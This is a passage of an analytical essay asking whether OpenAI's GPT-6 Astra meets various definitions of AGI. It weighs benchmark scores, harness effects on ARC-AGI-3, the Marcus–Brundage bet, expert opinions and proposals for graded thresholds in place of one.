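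The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* support the assessment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months, which it was less likely to have seen in training, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, this ability alone would probably have been enough to ban Astra as a precursor to superintelligence, whether or not it was AGI.

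OpenAI's own charter is harder to apply. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that the company's definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. The launch results partly support her view. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, though Sol scored just 18.1%. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that figure covers only a subset of tasks that work offline, and it includes partial credit, so a model could score well without finishing any task.

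These scores can't establish whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't mean that Astra can do 41.4% of office work. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because its projects are real paid jobs. If the charter's definition also covers physical work, Astra is much further from meeting it.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, tests the growth definition by looking at real interest rates, which are rates adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so it takes higher rates to persuade them. Roytburg reports Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. Growth of 20% or more would therefore push rates far above their September level, although they had already risen by three to four points since 2021. This test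 measures what investors expect, and investors may be wrong. But it avoids a problem with share prices, which can fall on good news about AI if higher rates make future profits worth less today.

The test result that best supported calling Astra AGI was probably its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems on which Sol had scored 83.0%. Astra looks less exceptional on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader measure in OpenAI's own table that combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general ability should probably say the same of Fable 5.1, even though nobody declared an AGI era when it launched.

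### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The critics' preferred test came from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

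| Task, shortened | Related evidence on Astra from September |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect score in ARC-AGI-3's small games |
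| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from a legal software company |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Helped prove new results about prime numbers |
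| Convert any written proof into a form that a computer can check | Formalized a proof of a famous problem |

None of this evidence completes a task under the terms of the bet. Games on a grid are much simpler than most video games, and formalizing one proof is much less than being able to formalize any proof. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. The relevant task requires "little or no human involvement", so a judge would need to know how much of the work was Astra's.

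When Astra was released, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. His remarks were reposted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He had not had early access to Astra, so he was describing earlier systems.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The first complaint is fair, because hardly anyone can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Roytburg is wrong to present the ten tasks as things that a well-educated adult can do. Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten, so failing three very hard creative tasks is enough to lose him the bet. The second complaint is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage (2024) dated their list 30 December 2024, ten months before the "well-educated adult" definition, which Marcus also helped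 to write, came out. Marcus already had both standards when he answered Huang, and he used the harder one.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model on the same private games. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other setup, called the provider adapter, let Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed the older parts of the record when it grew too long.

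| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest effort setting with its reasoning kept than at its highest setting without it. The headline claim about efficiency also depends on this harness. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as its human baseline. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

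ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. But the other harness arguably allows a fairer comparison with people. The human players did not have their thoughts erased between moves, and a person who had to rely on brief notes would probably also do worse. OpenAI says its settings match real use and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

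The comparison with other models is less fair. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol, which did not have the same settings. A commenter in kibae's discussion thread *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with them. The software company MindStudio reports roughly 38% for an earlier OpenAI model that had also started at 7.8%. Neither figure is as reliable as ARC Prize's own tests, but they suggest that the harness explains part of the difference and the model explains more. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol when both used the standard harness and, going by the 30% estimate, about three times as high when both used the better one.

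A harness can also do much more than preserve reasoning. In August, before Astra's release, Nvidia reported that its agent software had solved all 183 levels of the public version of ARC-AGI-3 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Developers can study the public games in advance, so this was an easier test than the private one. Even so, if a near-perfect score were enough for AGI, Nvidia's combination of software and models would have had a claim to it before Astra did.

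ARC Prize tried a third arrangement in which Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

The boundary is harder to draw when several models contribute. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems did together. Both models' work could count toward a claim that OpenAI's technology has reached AGI, but only the formalization and verification could count toward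 a claim that Astra has.

Definitions also differ on whether one system must do all the tasks. The bet between Marcus and Brundage refers to "AI systems", so one system could apparently write the screenplay and another the code. But according to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no "single system" would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

A sensible rule would be to count everything an ordinary customer gets with the product, without special preparation for the test, and to give the human comparison group similar help. By this rule, Astra's retained reasoning counts, but tools built for one benchmark and unreleased models do not. The rule would also affect Astra's score for long-term memory, because Astra can keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work, which Hendrycks and colleagues might regard as a workaround for a poor memory. Brockman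 told Stratechery that whether memories are stored in the model itself or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system learns and adapts. That is probably true for an employer, but where the memories are stored may be the main question for someone studying how minds work.

### What the experts concluded

Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. Predicting the next word of a text requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. In people, however, brain damage can destroy language and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

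In February 2026, seven months before Astra, a comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reached a similar verdict. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* argued that it does by reasonable standards, including Turing's. No person is perfect or knows every field, so the comment does not require either of a generally intelligent system, nor does it require the system to work as a human mind does. This argument is strong against definitions that no human could meet, but weaker against the charter, because an ordinary employee may know only one field and still be able to finish the job.

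Other researchers think something is missing. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. He also said that it only does faster what he could do himself, but that is hard to accept for research mathematics, where Astra helped improve a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on large gaps between primes. Bach objects to how much computing power and training text current models need, and thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person.

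ARC Prize's cost figures give Bach some support. People received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, enough to pay for nearly a thousand successful human attempts, and the public version of the test has only 25 games. Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost far more.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in ability but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI. His example was weak evidence about Astra, however, because it involved GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists. Forrester took a middle position and called AGI real but barely competent.

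These people mostly accept the same test results. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every score in OpenAI's table and still disagree, because Agüera y Arcas looks at how wide a range of things a system can do, while Bach looks at how much it needs in order to learn them.

### The case for giving up the single threshold

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They argue that it also lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system is supposed to do everything. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and giving more people a say in choosing them.

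Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that reaching a particular level of ability won't suddenly transform the economy or bring disaster, because the effects depend on how people adopt the technology, and adoption is slow. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which no observer could have missed. Events since Astra's release fit this argument fairly well, since most businesses had no reason to notice if AGI did arrive on 3 September. The argument is less convincing about hacking, where one attacker with a capable model can do damage long before most companies adopt one.

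Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard talk of general intelligence as a way to sell products. Huang's post is a good example of this. They also trace the idea of a single measurable intelligence to IQ testing and its historical ties to eugenics. But a term that salespeople misuse can still have a useful technical meaning, and several of the definitions in the table do not assume that intelligence is a single quantity.

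Aguilera Briones treats the disagreement as permanent. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts", such as art or democracy, which competent speakers keep disputing because the words express approval as well as describe. More evidence about what machines can do will not end such a dispute. He therefore proposes that anyone asked to accept a definition should also examine who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it.

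Applied to September 2026, this audit counts against Huang and Brockman, whose companies gain from a declaration of AGI. It also applies to Marcus, who has staked money and his reputation on the opposite answer, although his bet leaves the decision to a panel. A financial interest does not make a definition false, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges, but it is a reason to want someone else to certify that AGI has been reached.

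His diagnosis fits only part of the dispute over Astra. Five verdicts in the table are "untested", and more testing could settle most of those. An evaluator could test Astra on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, and a panel could judge the ten tasks. People would still disagree about which results should be called AGI.

### Several thresholds instead of one

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has answered those who would drop the term "AGI" by comparing it to a destination that is clear from afar and vague on arrival. A driver in Edinburgh can follow signs to London without knowing which street marks the city's edge. The edge matters only when the driver is close, and by then the driver needs an address. Similarly, "AGI" was a good enough name in 2005 for what a few researchers wanted to build, but it can be a poor answer to the question of what Astra is. Irving's comparison defends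 the term's past usefulness better than its present usefulness, so a more exact term is still needed.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a graded alternative in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A system is a "one-hour AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour for each. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer simple questions, and a one-year AGI would have to carry out long projects. Ngo adds a second number for the size of a human team, and describes superintelligence as roughly a system that would outperform all eight billion people working for a year.

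Ngo's scale suits systems that are good at short tasks and unreliable at long ones. Its result for GPT-6 depends on the required success rate, because the model's reported working time is far shorter at 80% than at 50%. The scale also has an old problem, because applying Ngo's phrase "most cognitive tasks" requires a list of cognitive tasks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, uses milestones tied to AI research instead. The first is a "superhuman coder", which can do the programming involved in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. The second is a system that does the same for every part of AI research, the third is vastly better than the best human at that research, and the fourth is vastly better than people at every cognitive task. The early milestones cover almost nothing but abilities that speed up AI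 development, so a system can meet them whether or not it can follow a film.

Forecasts of separate measures are also easier to check than a single forecast of AGI by a certain year, because they can be partly right. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the AI 2027 scenario with events item by item. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, and AI had sped up software research less than predicted.

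The drawback of using several thresholds is that a company can publicise whichever one it has passed and keep quiet about the rest. But a company can also act on a narrow threshold without first having to decide whether its model is AGI, as OpenAI did with Astra. When OpenAI found that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, it delayed the release for more safety testing, and then limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.
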